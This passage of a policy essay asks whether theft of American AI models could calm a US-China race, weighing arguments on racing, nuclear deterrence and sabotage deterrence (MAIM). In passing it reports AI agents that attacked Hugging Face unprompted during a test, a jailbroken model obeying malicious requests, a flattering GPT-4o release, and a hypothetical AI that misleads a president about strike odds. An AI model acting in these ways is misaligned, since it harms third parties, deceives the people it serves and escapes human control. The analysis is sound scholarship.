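Another weakness of the example is that it treats a country as one decision-maker. American companies build models largely to sell them, and a stolen copy running in a Chinese government data center takes few of their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept building more powerful models despite reported weaknesses in their security, so the risk of theft does not seem to have discouraged the companies so far. It might discourage a government that was paying for the race itself, if that government knew how likely theft was.

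### A race that defeats itself

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to be the first to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to such proposals by reasoning from their supporters' premises. They grant that the first state to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, would gain a decisive military advantage. They also grant that governments are well informed and care above all about survival, which is close to Waltz's picture of states.

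Katzke and Futerman argue that if both premises are true, the race is dangerous at every stage. The trailing country would see its rival's project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centers or chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly turned to military force. If the project survived, its builders would have a system strong enough to overwhelm a great power's armed forces, and that system would endanger them too if they lost control. If they kept control, a handful of Americans would hold power that no court or legislature could check, which would defeat the purpose of beating an authoritarian rival.

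Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improves gradually, other states can build their own systems and keep roughly level. No state could then win a decisive advantage, so none would have reason to race for one or to attack a country that was racing.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one holding back. In their illustration, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is above one in nine. With these numbers, a government needs very little trust in its rival to choose restraint, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still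 support an agreement.

The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for the country that holds back alone. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a state concerned with survival regards being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If the payoff is −20 instead, restraint is better only when *q* is above about 72 percent. Few American or Chinese officials would trust the other country that much.

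Another of their examples shows how a government could knowingly take a terrible risk. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and it considers Chinese dominance equally bad. It builds anyway because it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. An agreement that cut the Chinese chance below 10 percent would lead the United States not to build, even if it did not fully trust the agreement.

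Katzke and Futerman come closer than the other writers to asking how theft would affect peace. They write that an American project creates a dilemma, because rivals may keep pace with it if their espionage works and may attack if it fails. They mean this as a reason not to start the project, and they do not recommend weak security. But it follows from their argument that a Chinese government with a copy of the American model would have less reason to bomb the data center that trained it, and that very good security could make an attack more likely.

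They think an attack could also be avoided if China believed it had a good chance of winning. That requires a very close race, in which both countries put nearly everything into building superintelligence and nothing into safety. So parity might reduce the danger of an attack while increasing the danger of an accident, and those who want a lead worry mainly about an accident.

### The case for a lead

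Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two ways the competition could go by 2028. In one, the United States tightens its controls on advanced chips, stops the unauthorized distillation of American models and gets 12 to 24 months ahead. China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies release in 2028, and democracies can use the time to set rules. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects companies in both countries to respond by releasing models sooner and testing them less, and governments to delay regulation for fear of losing ground. It also thinks safety talks with China would go best if the American lead were large.

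The company supports this claim with figures on Chinese practice. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are reasons to worry about a powerful Chinese model, including one built on stolen technology, but they are weaker evidence that a close race causes carelessness, since the Chinese companies were behind at the time.

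In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives two safety reasons for wanting more time. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And during a test in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's autonomous AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei thinks that slowing down enough to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time making sure their systems do what people intend.

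He also sets a limit on the slowdown, in a passage quoted by Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI policy. He writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. The lead of about six months that 80,000 Hours reports would allow only part of the year or two that Amodei wants, while Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months would cover it.

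Theft would eliminate the time that a lead leaves for testing. For example, an American laboratory might have a model that can do most of the work of AI research, and be able to reach superintelligence in eight months at full speed. A Chinese laboratory without the model would need at least a year to build its equal, and then perhaps five more months if everything went well. The Americans could therefore count on 17 months and spend nine of them on testing. If the Chinese laboratory stole the model, the Americans could count on only five months, which is less than the eight they need even without testing. With a fifth of the computing power, the Chinese laboratory would probably take more than three years, but a frightened government would plan for the five-month case.

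Amodei similarly wants better protection against model theft, as well as limits on chips and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In its paper about 2028, Anthropic makes the narrower argument that distillation and the evasion of chip controls keep China close, and calls distillation industrial espionage. One can infer that this argument applies even more strongly to stolen weights.

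Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it competes with the Chinese companies that its proposals would restrict. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used the fear of China to seek government contracts and looser regulation since 2017. Unlike them, Amodei wants his own industry to slow down too. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws that would require outside evaluators inside AI companies and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

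The best evidence that competition leads to carelessness comes from the American industry. In his paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that allows the company to relax its safeguards if competitors relax theirs. Companies had sometimes held a finished model back for many months two years earlier, but by the time he wrote, outside testers got between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of the speed, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more faults before release. He cites a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw because it flattered its users.

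These companies mostly compete with one another. Even if China were two years behind, OpenAI would still worry about Anthropic, and Anthropic about Google. So they won't use the breathing room from a national lead unless they or the government also restrain competition at home. Amodei recognizes this in proposing coordination and legislation. But Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump opposed calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who thinks that way would probably use a lead to go faster.

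Brundage wants standards that apply to every country, with inspections and rewards for taking part, and does not ask for a lead. He expects theft to keep other states close behind the United States in any case, with computing power as their main limit, and fears that they will use what they steal more recklessly. He also suggests that the United States and China might each prefer the other's AI to be secure, much as each would rather the other had firm control of its nuclear weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that weak security calms a race. Smaller states or criminals may also be able to steal a model that Chinese spies can copy, and the two-country example leaves them out.

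### How large a lead is enough

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favored implied that a larger lead was always better. Anthropic gives a figure but does not explain why a 12-month lead would be enough or a 24-month lead safer. In its favorable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028.

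Qian thinks the difficulty is largely psychological. Chinese models have consistently tested behind American ones over the past year, yet commentators have kept announcing that China is catching up. They cite its engineers, electricity and data, each of which she finds less impressive than it sounds. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that cannot make up for missing chips. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1 percent of the web, so developers in both countries train largely on the same Western material. If such evidence does not reassure people, a longer lead may not either, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation.

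She does not discuss how the theft of a model would affect this anxiety, but it would almost certainly make it worse. People who already suspect that the tests miss a hidden Chinese advantage would have an example of one. American officials might then want a larger margin than before, to cover thefts they had not yet discovered.

It is also unclear what the lead should be in. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, notes that one country could have the best model while the other had more robots, stronger cyber defenses or more factories using AI. Graham Webster of Stanford University writes in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that only American models can do some tasks, but a Chinese model may better serve a user who needs to run a strong model on their own machines without the developer's permission. By that measure, a thief with American weights would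 have both the more capable model and the freedom to run it without permission.

A lead large enough to make Americans comfortable may frighten the Chinese government. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. This is the danger Copeland describes, with China as the country that expects to decline. Amodei's reasoning includes no upper limit on the lead to guard against this danger. If attack is the main worry, the case for parity looks stronger.

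The two camps also disagree about when China would accept limits on AI. Anthropic expects China to negotiate if the US is in a strong position. Goldstein and Salib expect agreement when both countries have something to lose, and a weaker China would have good reason to reject a deal that kept it behind. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer says that China takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". But in September 2026, when American models were ahead, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. This only slightly supports Anthropic's view, because agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to limits.

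### Whether overreaction is still the lesser evil

Waltz preferred overreaction to miscalculation because he thought overreaction would, at worst, waste money and lead to limited wars. A government that overreacts in AI might push its companies to train faster and skip tests, or put new models into military use before anyone understands them. The harm would depend on how dangerous those systems are. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Katzke and Futerman describe a loss of control that could threaten human survival. Waltz did not include harms that large among the results of overreacting.

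Suppose that two alert rivals cut the chance of a great war over a decade from 5 percent to 3 by responding promptly to each other, but their hurry raises the chance of an equally destructive AI accident from 1 percent to 4. They are then less safe overall. If the accident risk rises only to 2 percent, they are safer, and Waltz is still right to rank overreaction as the lesser danger. Nobody knows the real figures, and experts differ widely on the risk of losing control, so his ranking can no longer be taken for granted. People who think advanced AI will be easy to control can still accept it, because they expect overreaction to waste chips and electricity, much as it produced unneeded warheads in the Cold War.

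Waltz also expected two rivals to learn from their mistakes. The attack on Hugging Face taught the AI industry a lesson while doing fairly little harm. Afterwards Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed. Washington and Beijing both rejected the proposal but later agreed on the dialogue and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is some evidence of the correction Waltz described, but the correction was slow and followed an accident in which nobody was hurt. Rivals can learn this way only if they survive their mistakes and have enough time between them to change course.

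If the Americans discovered the theft, they would probably secure their laboratories and try to rebuild their lead. In the earlier example, better security could cut the chance of theft from 95 percent to 50 percent, which would make racing worthwhile again. China would then be racing with a better model than it had before the theft. Any calm that parity produced might therefore last only until the Americans found out, because their response would remove the insecurity that was supposed to keep the two countries from racing.

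## The view that nuclear weapons matter more than the AI balance

Most advocates of AI parity and most advocates of an AI lead believe that a country far enough ahead in AI could dominate its rival. James Fearon of Stanford University doubts this if the rival has nuclear weapons, and explains why in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean anything from today's models to superintelligence, because he wants his argument to hold for all of them.

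### What nuclear weapons changed

For most of history, an army had to defeat the enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they removed this step, an idea he takes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy. A country losing on the battlefield can still use them, so an invader risks its own cities even if its troops are winning.

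Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Without nuclear weapons, it would need a strong ally to hold off a determined great power. With them, Fearon argues, it is quite safe from invasion, although the United States has thousands more warheads. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says the combined American and South Korean economies are a thousand times the size of the North's. If an advantage that large gives so little control over a nuclear state, the wealth that AI might bring would probably not give much more. But the example is weakened by the half-century between the Korean War and North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, when nobody invaded it either, partly because it could bombard Seoul.

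Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. In a crisis each government "bids" by taking steps that make nuclear war more likely, such as putting its forces on alert, until one gives way. The side that cares more about the outcome wins, even if it is weaker. The crisis can still end in nuclear war, which Fearon thinks becomes more likely the more both sides care. He names Taiwan, along with Berlin, Cuba and Kashmir, as the kind of issue that could lead to nuclear war.

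### Why better AI would not undo it

To end its vulnerability to a rival's nuclear weapons, a country would have to destroy all of them before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards. Fearon thinks neither will become feasible.

A disarming strike must hit submarines, missile trucks, bombers and buried warhead stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps have to go right, and nobody can rehearse them against the real target. If a strike depended on 1,000 separate steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, all of them would work only 37 percent of the time. Planners could improve the odds by aiming several weapons at each target, but they would still be guessing how reliable each step is. An AI system planning the strike could not learn from its mistakes every day, as one that manages air traffic can.

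Greater intelligence also cannot supply information that does not exist yet. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, no computer can predict the choice. Edward Geist of RAND, whom Fearon cites, argues that combining data from many sensors to find every hidden weapon may be too large a problem for any computer. Winter-Levy does not go that far, but he and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, also expect the search to remain very hard. Seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine could lose dozens of cities.

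An attacker might instead use AI to break into the computers and communications that carry launch orders. Fearon proposes air-gapping those systems, or keeping them off outside networks, more strictly than governments do now. An attack on communications would also only delay retaliation, since the weapons would still exist. Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country.

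Missile defense has to work within about 30 minutes and tell real warheads from decoys, which usually cost less than interceptors. Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and asks why a small nuclear device would be different. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

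He makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, including those of leaders and officers. He thinks this is fanciful, and adds that if it happened, nuclear deterrence might not be among our five worst problems.

### What follows for a stolen model

Fearon does not discuss how a theft would affect the risk of war, but his argument clearly implies that neither an American lead nor parity by theft would much change the risk of a deliberate war between the great powers. If he is right, both governments would still know the consequences of a war, even if a secret theft left them unsure of their relative strength. Winning the AI race would also be worth less, because it would not give the winner control over the other country.

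The implication is weakest for Taiwan. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a country take territory that its opponent does not consider vital, and gives the example of a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If that attempt succeeded because of a stolen model, the United States would have to choose between accepting the loss and raising the risk of nuclear war. Theft could therefore change which government faced that choice, even though each country could still destroy the other.

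Fearon also makes a small argument for parity in conventional war. If both sides can break into each other's military software, each has to worry that its own systems will fail in battle, and he thinks this could make both slower to attack. If only one side can, it may be able to blind its opponent and win quickly. A stolen model that gave China the same hacking skills as the United States could therefore reduce the risk of an attack, though Fearon regards the effect as mild, and it depends on both sides knowing that they are vulnerable.

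### China's ability to retaliate

The argument applies to China only if Chinese forces could survive an American attack. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads and 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States. Over 300 of those launchers may have missiles assigned to them. China has also built or started some 350 new missile silos, and has six ballistic missile submarines with 12 launch tubes each. These are outside estimates, since China has never published the size of its arsenal.

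The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It earlier projected 1,500 by 2035, a figure that recent reports omit and that is less than half the current American stockpile. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the expansion will produce parity, but they also say no adversary could stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because it can hide launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas. If the possibility of retaliation is enough to deter, as Waltz thought, China can deter an attack without matching the American arsenal.

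China is thought to store nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, which makes its force more vulnerable to a surprise attack because it would need some warning before it could retaliate in full. Kristensen and colleagues expect rising tension before an attack to give China time to load the warheads onto the missiles. A Chinese government that believed American AI could find its launchers quickly might not want to rely on having that time.

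### The case that a lead could break deterrence

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues against Fearon's view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He accepts that a disarming strike has been infeasible, but attributes this mostly to cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. He thinks AI could cut the cost of designing and building military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large AI lead could then afford satellites to watch the oceans and roads, swarms of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

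He also thinks leaders could find a strike easier to contemplate. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

Pimpale's figures support a smaller change than he describes. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold drop would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, before counting decoys. His cost evidence comes from two American rocket companies, which spend roughly half to 70 percent of their money on research, engineering and administration. If AI did all that work for free, their costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's. He expects factory work and parts to become cheaper too, which could lower costs further, but a hundredfold drop requires savings almost everywhere.

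Cheaper hardware would also not solve the testing problem Fearon raises. A country could build ten times as many sensors and still not know whether it had found the last submarine. Cost does matter, though, because cheaper hardware would let the country aim more weapons at every suspected target.

Others imagine faster progress. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which robot factories turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile. A paper from OpenAI describes one in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, navies would have about a century's worth of progress, and submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might no longer be safe. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, but they show that Fearon's conclusion depends most on the assumption that defenders will have time to respond.

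Winter-Levy and Lalwani take that possibility seriously. For a time during the Cold War, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union eventually built quieter submarines, and the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole fleet at once. A similar American advantage today could be harder to notice if it came from better software for analyzing data that US satellites already collect, because China would see no new equipment.

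If Pimpale is right about costs, a theft that gave China the same AI would help protect its deterrent. If both countries cut their costs tenfold, a missile would cost $100,000 and an interceptor $1 million, which would restore the old ratio of ten to one. This assumes that China could turn the stolen model into factories and weapons as fast as the United States. The argument also applies better to missile defense than to hiding submarines. If both countries could track submarines cheaply, each government might fear that the other would strike first, and the nuclear balance could become less stable despite parity in AI.

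### Whether a country can have enough AI

Nuclear weapons are absolute in Waltz's sense only if enough of them can survive an attack. Whether they can depends on how well one side hides them relative to how well the other side can find them. Fearon in effect argues that the hiding side has such a large advantage that a better AI on the searching side makes little difference.

A country that only wants to protect its nuclear forces may reach a level of AI beyond which it needs no more. Many of the defenses that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe, such as netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks, need no advanced AI. The country would also need software good enough to find the flaws in its own command systems, and how good it must be depends on the attacker's software. China might reach that level without stealing anything. On Pimpale's account, no fixed level is enough, because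 each fall in the leader's costs raises the number of missiles and launchers the other country needs.

Outside nuclear forces, AI has so many uses that no single level of capability could count as enough. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and notes the common objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. A government with enough AI for an early-warning system might still not have enough to win an air battle or keep its industries competitive.

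How long a theft would matter also depends on whether a country can have enough of the stolen technology. Soviet spies penetrated the American atomic bomb project, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Once it had enough weapons that could survive an attack, it no longer mattered much who had designed the first one. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen suggests that being first to the bomb mattered a great deal in the Second World War but that being second mattered much less in the Cold War. A stolen AI model would lose value as the Americans released better ones, unless it gave China enough protection.

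### Acting on a false belief

Even if Fearon is right about what AI can do, he could be wrong about the risk of war. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same volume, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe and expect about AI. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it may attack while it still can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that the "mere impression" of such a capability could undermine deterrence.

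*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the AI race, includes a formula that helps show how much the decision to strike first depends on the attacker's belief that the strike will succeed. A strike is worthwhile only if winning is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of launching it. If D is 100 and I is zero, winning must be worth more than 100 when the chance of success is 50 percent, about 5 when it is 95 percent, and about 1 when it is 99 percent.

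Leaders have only their own estimate of π. If an AI system persuaded a president that π was 99 percent when it was really 50, a strike would look about a hundred times easier to justify. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept such a claim without question. Leaders also do not decide on nuclear war by expected value alone. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had the bomb, and Winter-Levy thinks political and ethical constraints were part of the reason.

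The paper applies its formula only to nuclear war. For the AI race, it assumes that the winner dominates completely and the loser cannot retaliate. Fearon rejects that assumption because the loser would still have its nuclear weapons.

Mueller describes a path to war in which AI must first make leaders more interested in using force, and they must then decide that an attack is worth its risks. He warns that a leadership facing decisive defeat might feel as Japan's did in 1941, when desperation led it into a disastrous war. But he thinks China might have no interest in attacking, because it could let American companies make the discoveries, collect the results through espionage and concentrate on using the technology. An attack on American laboratories would then destroy something China was benefiting from.

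A theft might also correct some false beliefs. Chinese officers with a copy of the best American model could test it against their own command systems and use it to search for their own launchers. They might find that their forces were safer than they feared, or find weaknesses and fix them. They would learn less about newer models or about American sensors, and finding submarines depends heavily on sensors. But American officials who discovered the theft might have new fears about what China had learned.

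### The price of staying safe

Fearon concedes that deterrence could survive but with serious drawbacks. If AI weakened a country's ability to retaliate, the country would try to restore it, and the resulting arms race could create new dangers. Even then, he thinks a planned attack is unlikely. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each government fears that the other will strike first.

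Steps that make weapons harder to destroy can also make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy's examples include driving mobile launchers faster and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch in case the enemy cuts off their superiors. The Pentagon believes China is moving toward launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land, which would leave its leaders minutes to judge whether an alarm was real. Kristensen and colleagues do not think the evidence proves such a shift. They add that a larger arsenal could make Chinese leaders less worried about its survival, and so less likely to overreact.

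Most of this buildup has reasons other than AI, including American missile defenses and China's wish to protect its forces from a first strike. But a large American AI lead would add to the pressure to build, and parity by theft might relieve some of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union had such a system, Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

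Automation could also change the auctions that Fearon describes. A threat to start a nuclear war is usually hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether handing the decision to a machine would make a threat more convincing. They asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when it came through an automated system. People answering a survey may behave differently from a cabinet in a real crisis. Still, the result suggests that a government could gain an advantage in an auction without better AI than its opponent, since the Soviet Union built Dead Hand with Cold War computers.

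## The view that the threat of sabotage would keep the balance

If Fearon is right, a country that loses the AI race still has its nuclear weapons to protect it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang disagreed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state with the only superintelligence might be able to overwhelm even a nuclear-armed rival, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence first. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

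### How the threat would work

The reasoning starts, like Katzke and Futerman's, with a trailing country that fears for its survival whether its rival controls a superintelligence or loses control of it. It therefore has a reason to stop its rival's project even if it thinks the rival means well. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

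They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A country that started one with a lead of a few months could end it with an overwhelming advantage.

The threat has several steps, which its proponents call an escalation ladder. A worried government first spies on its rival's AI project to see how far along it is. It can then interfere with training covertly, attack the project's computers openly, strike the data centers and, at the top, threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis adds that the attacker may also need the early steps to find out whether milder measures are enough.

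Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a stalemate because leading AI projects are easy to damage. Training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Protecting a project against these threats would take time and money that a racing country would rather spend on AI.

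*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as close to the current situation. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed making the same case, is more cautious and describes the great powers as entering such a situation "soon". The cautious version fits the evidence better. Abecassis asks why, if the logic already applies, the world has not seen threats or sabotage against AI projects beyond export controls. Some sabotage could be secret, but a threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it.

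Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would then attack the American project and delay it by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three are true is therefore about 25 percent. These estimates are one researcher's guesses, but they show how someone can find each claim likely and still doubt that all of them are true.

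### Theft and sabotage through the same opening

Weak security at AI companies helps spies copy a model and can also help them damage it. Hendrycks and Khoja list lax security among the reasons states can sabotage AI projects. They also warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either theft or sabotage. Delaney advises people who favor MAIM not to pursue level 5 security, the top of RAND's scale. Weaker security lets rivals see more of a project and makes cyberattacks on it more effective, so they have less need for missiles.

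None of them says that the same weakness could produce both parity and deterrence. That is an inference from what they do say, and it is only partly true. Spies who controlled the computers a company uses to train its models might be able to copy the finished model or sabotage the next one, but spies who could only read the company's stored old models could steal those models without being able to sabotage anything.

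Theft and sabotage also interfere with each other. A victim that notices sabotage will search its systems and close the opening, which ends the theft as well. A Chinese government that was receiving each new American model would therefore have a good reason not to sabotage American training. A threat of sabotage also works only if the victim knows about it, which conflicts with keeping the theft secret. A general belief that American companies are open to attack could still deter American officials, and published reports about weak security probably encourage that belief.

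In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney treat theft as a reason to doubt MAIM. Much like Katzke and Futerman, they suggest that if China could keep up by stealing models, it would not face an American dominance that could justify an attack. A reader defending MAIM replied in a comment that stealing weights is arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

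This could last as long as the thefts kept succeeding, including during an intelligence recursion. It would become dangerous when they stopped. If the Americans discovered the theft and secured their companies, China would lose its supply of models and its quieter means of sabotage at the same time, just as it came to expect a growing American lead. *Against racing to AGI* argues that once cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer worked, deterrence under MAIM would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

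### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compared MAIM with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff between two powers with second-strike capability, but the two arrangements are less alike than their names suggest.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat puts at risk | The rival's cities | The rival's AI project, and other targets at the top of the ladder |
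| When a government carries it out | After the rival attacks | Before the rival succeeds |
| How long the damage lasts | Decades or longer | Until the rival rebuilds |
| Whether the victim can identify the attacker | Usually | After a missile strike, but perhaps not after a cyberattack |

The difference in timing matters most for peace. A government that relies on nuclear retaliation can safely wait, even in a crisis, as long as its missiles would survive an attack. One that relies on MAIM could lose everything by waiting too long, so it has to keep judging whether it must attack now. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM therefore reverses Cold War logic. He credits the Cold War peace to the fact that neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy.

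Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures differ but think critics overstate the importance of the difference. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which also aim to act before a rival succeeds, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The closer precedent is the Soviet bomb project of the 1940s, which the United States let succeed.

A threat can also deter sabotage. Hatz mentions a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that rivals threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure. This is closer to nuclear deterrence, since nobody has to act unless somebody attacks first. But it would protect the leading country's advantage, so a trailing country that feared American dominance would have little reason to accept it.

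### Whether a wrecked project is punishment enough

In an earlier critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller object that a government loses about as much by obeying the threat as by defying it. A government that stops gives up its AI program, while one that carries on may lose its program to a rival's attack but at least has a chance of winning.

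Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to a government, stopping is worth 0, and a wrecked project is worth −5. Even if sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, racing is worth 10 − 4.5, or 5.5, on average. Stopping is better only if sabotage succeeds more than about 95 percent of the time. Now suppose that an attack on the project leads to a wider war, which is worth −300 to the government. Racing is then better than stopping only if the chance of an attack is below 25 percent.

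Deterrence by denial works by making the project likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment works by making the government worse off than if it had never tried. Abecassis thinks MAIM begins as denial and drifts toward punishment, because sabotage is likely to delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch training closely and can go back to a version they saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Abecassis has also seen exercises about an AI race in which the teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly.

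Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild data centers or move training elsewhere. A stolen model would be especially hard to get rid of. The United States could destroy the chips China ran it on, but the Chinese government could keep copies of the model in as many places as it liked.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Defending a project takes money that the rival could have spent on research. If only the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, provoke sabotage, the rival has a reason to use safer ones. If it still pursues a recursion behind heavy defenses, it reveals what it intends. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government expecting sabotage would seek dominance regardless of the consequences. Abecassis allows that they might be right about this, since risk-averse leaders may refuse a gamble that looks good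 on average.

A country at parity may gain more from delaying its rival than one far behind. If China had caught up by theft and then delayed the next American model by six months, it would stay equal for about six more months. The same delay would hardly matter if China were three years behind.

### Where the line lies

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI companies improve their models a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China is supposed to object. A country can reach superintelligence through a long series of small advances, none of which seems worth a war.

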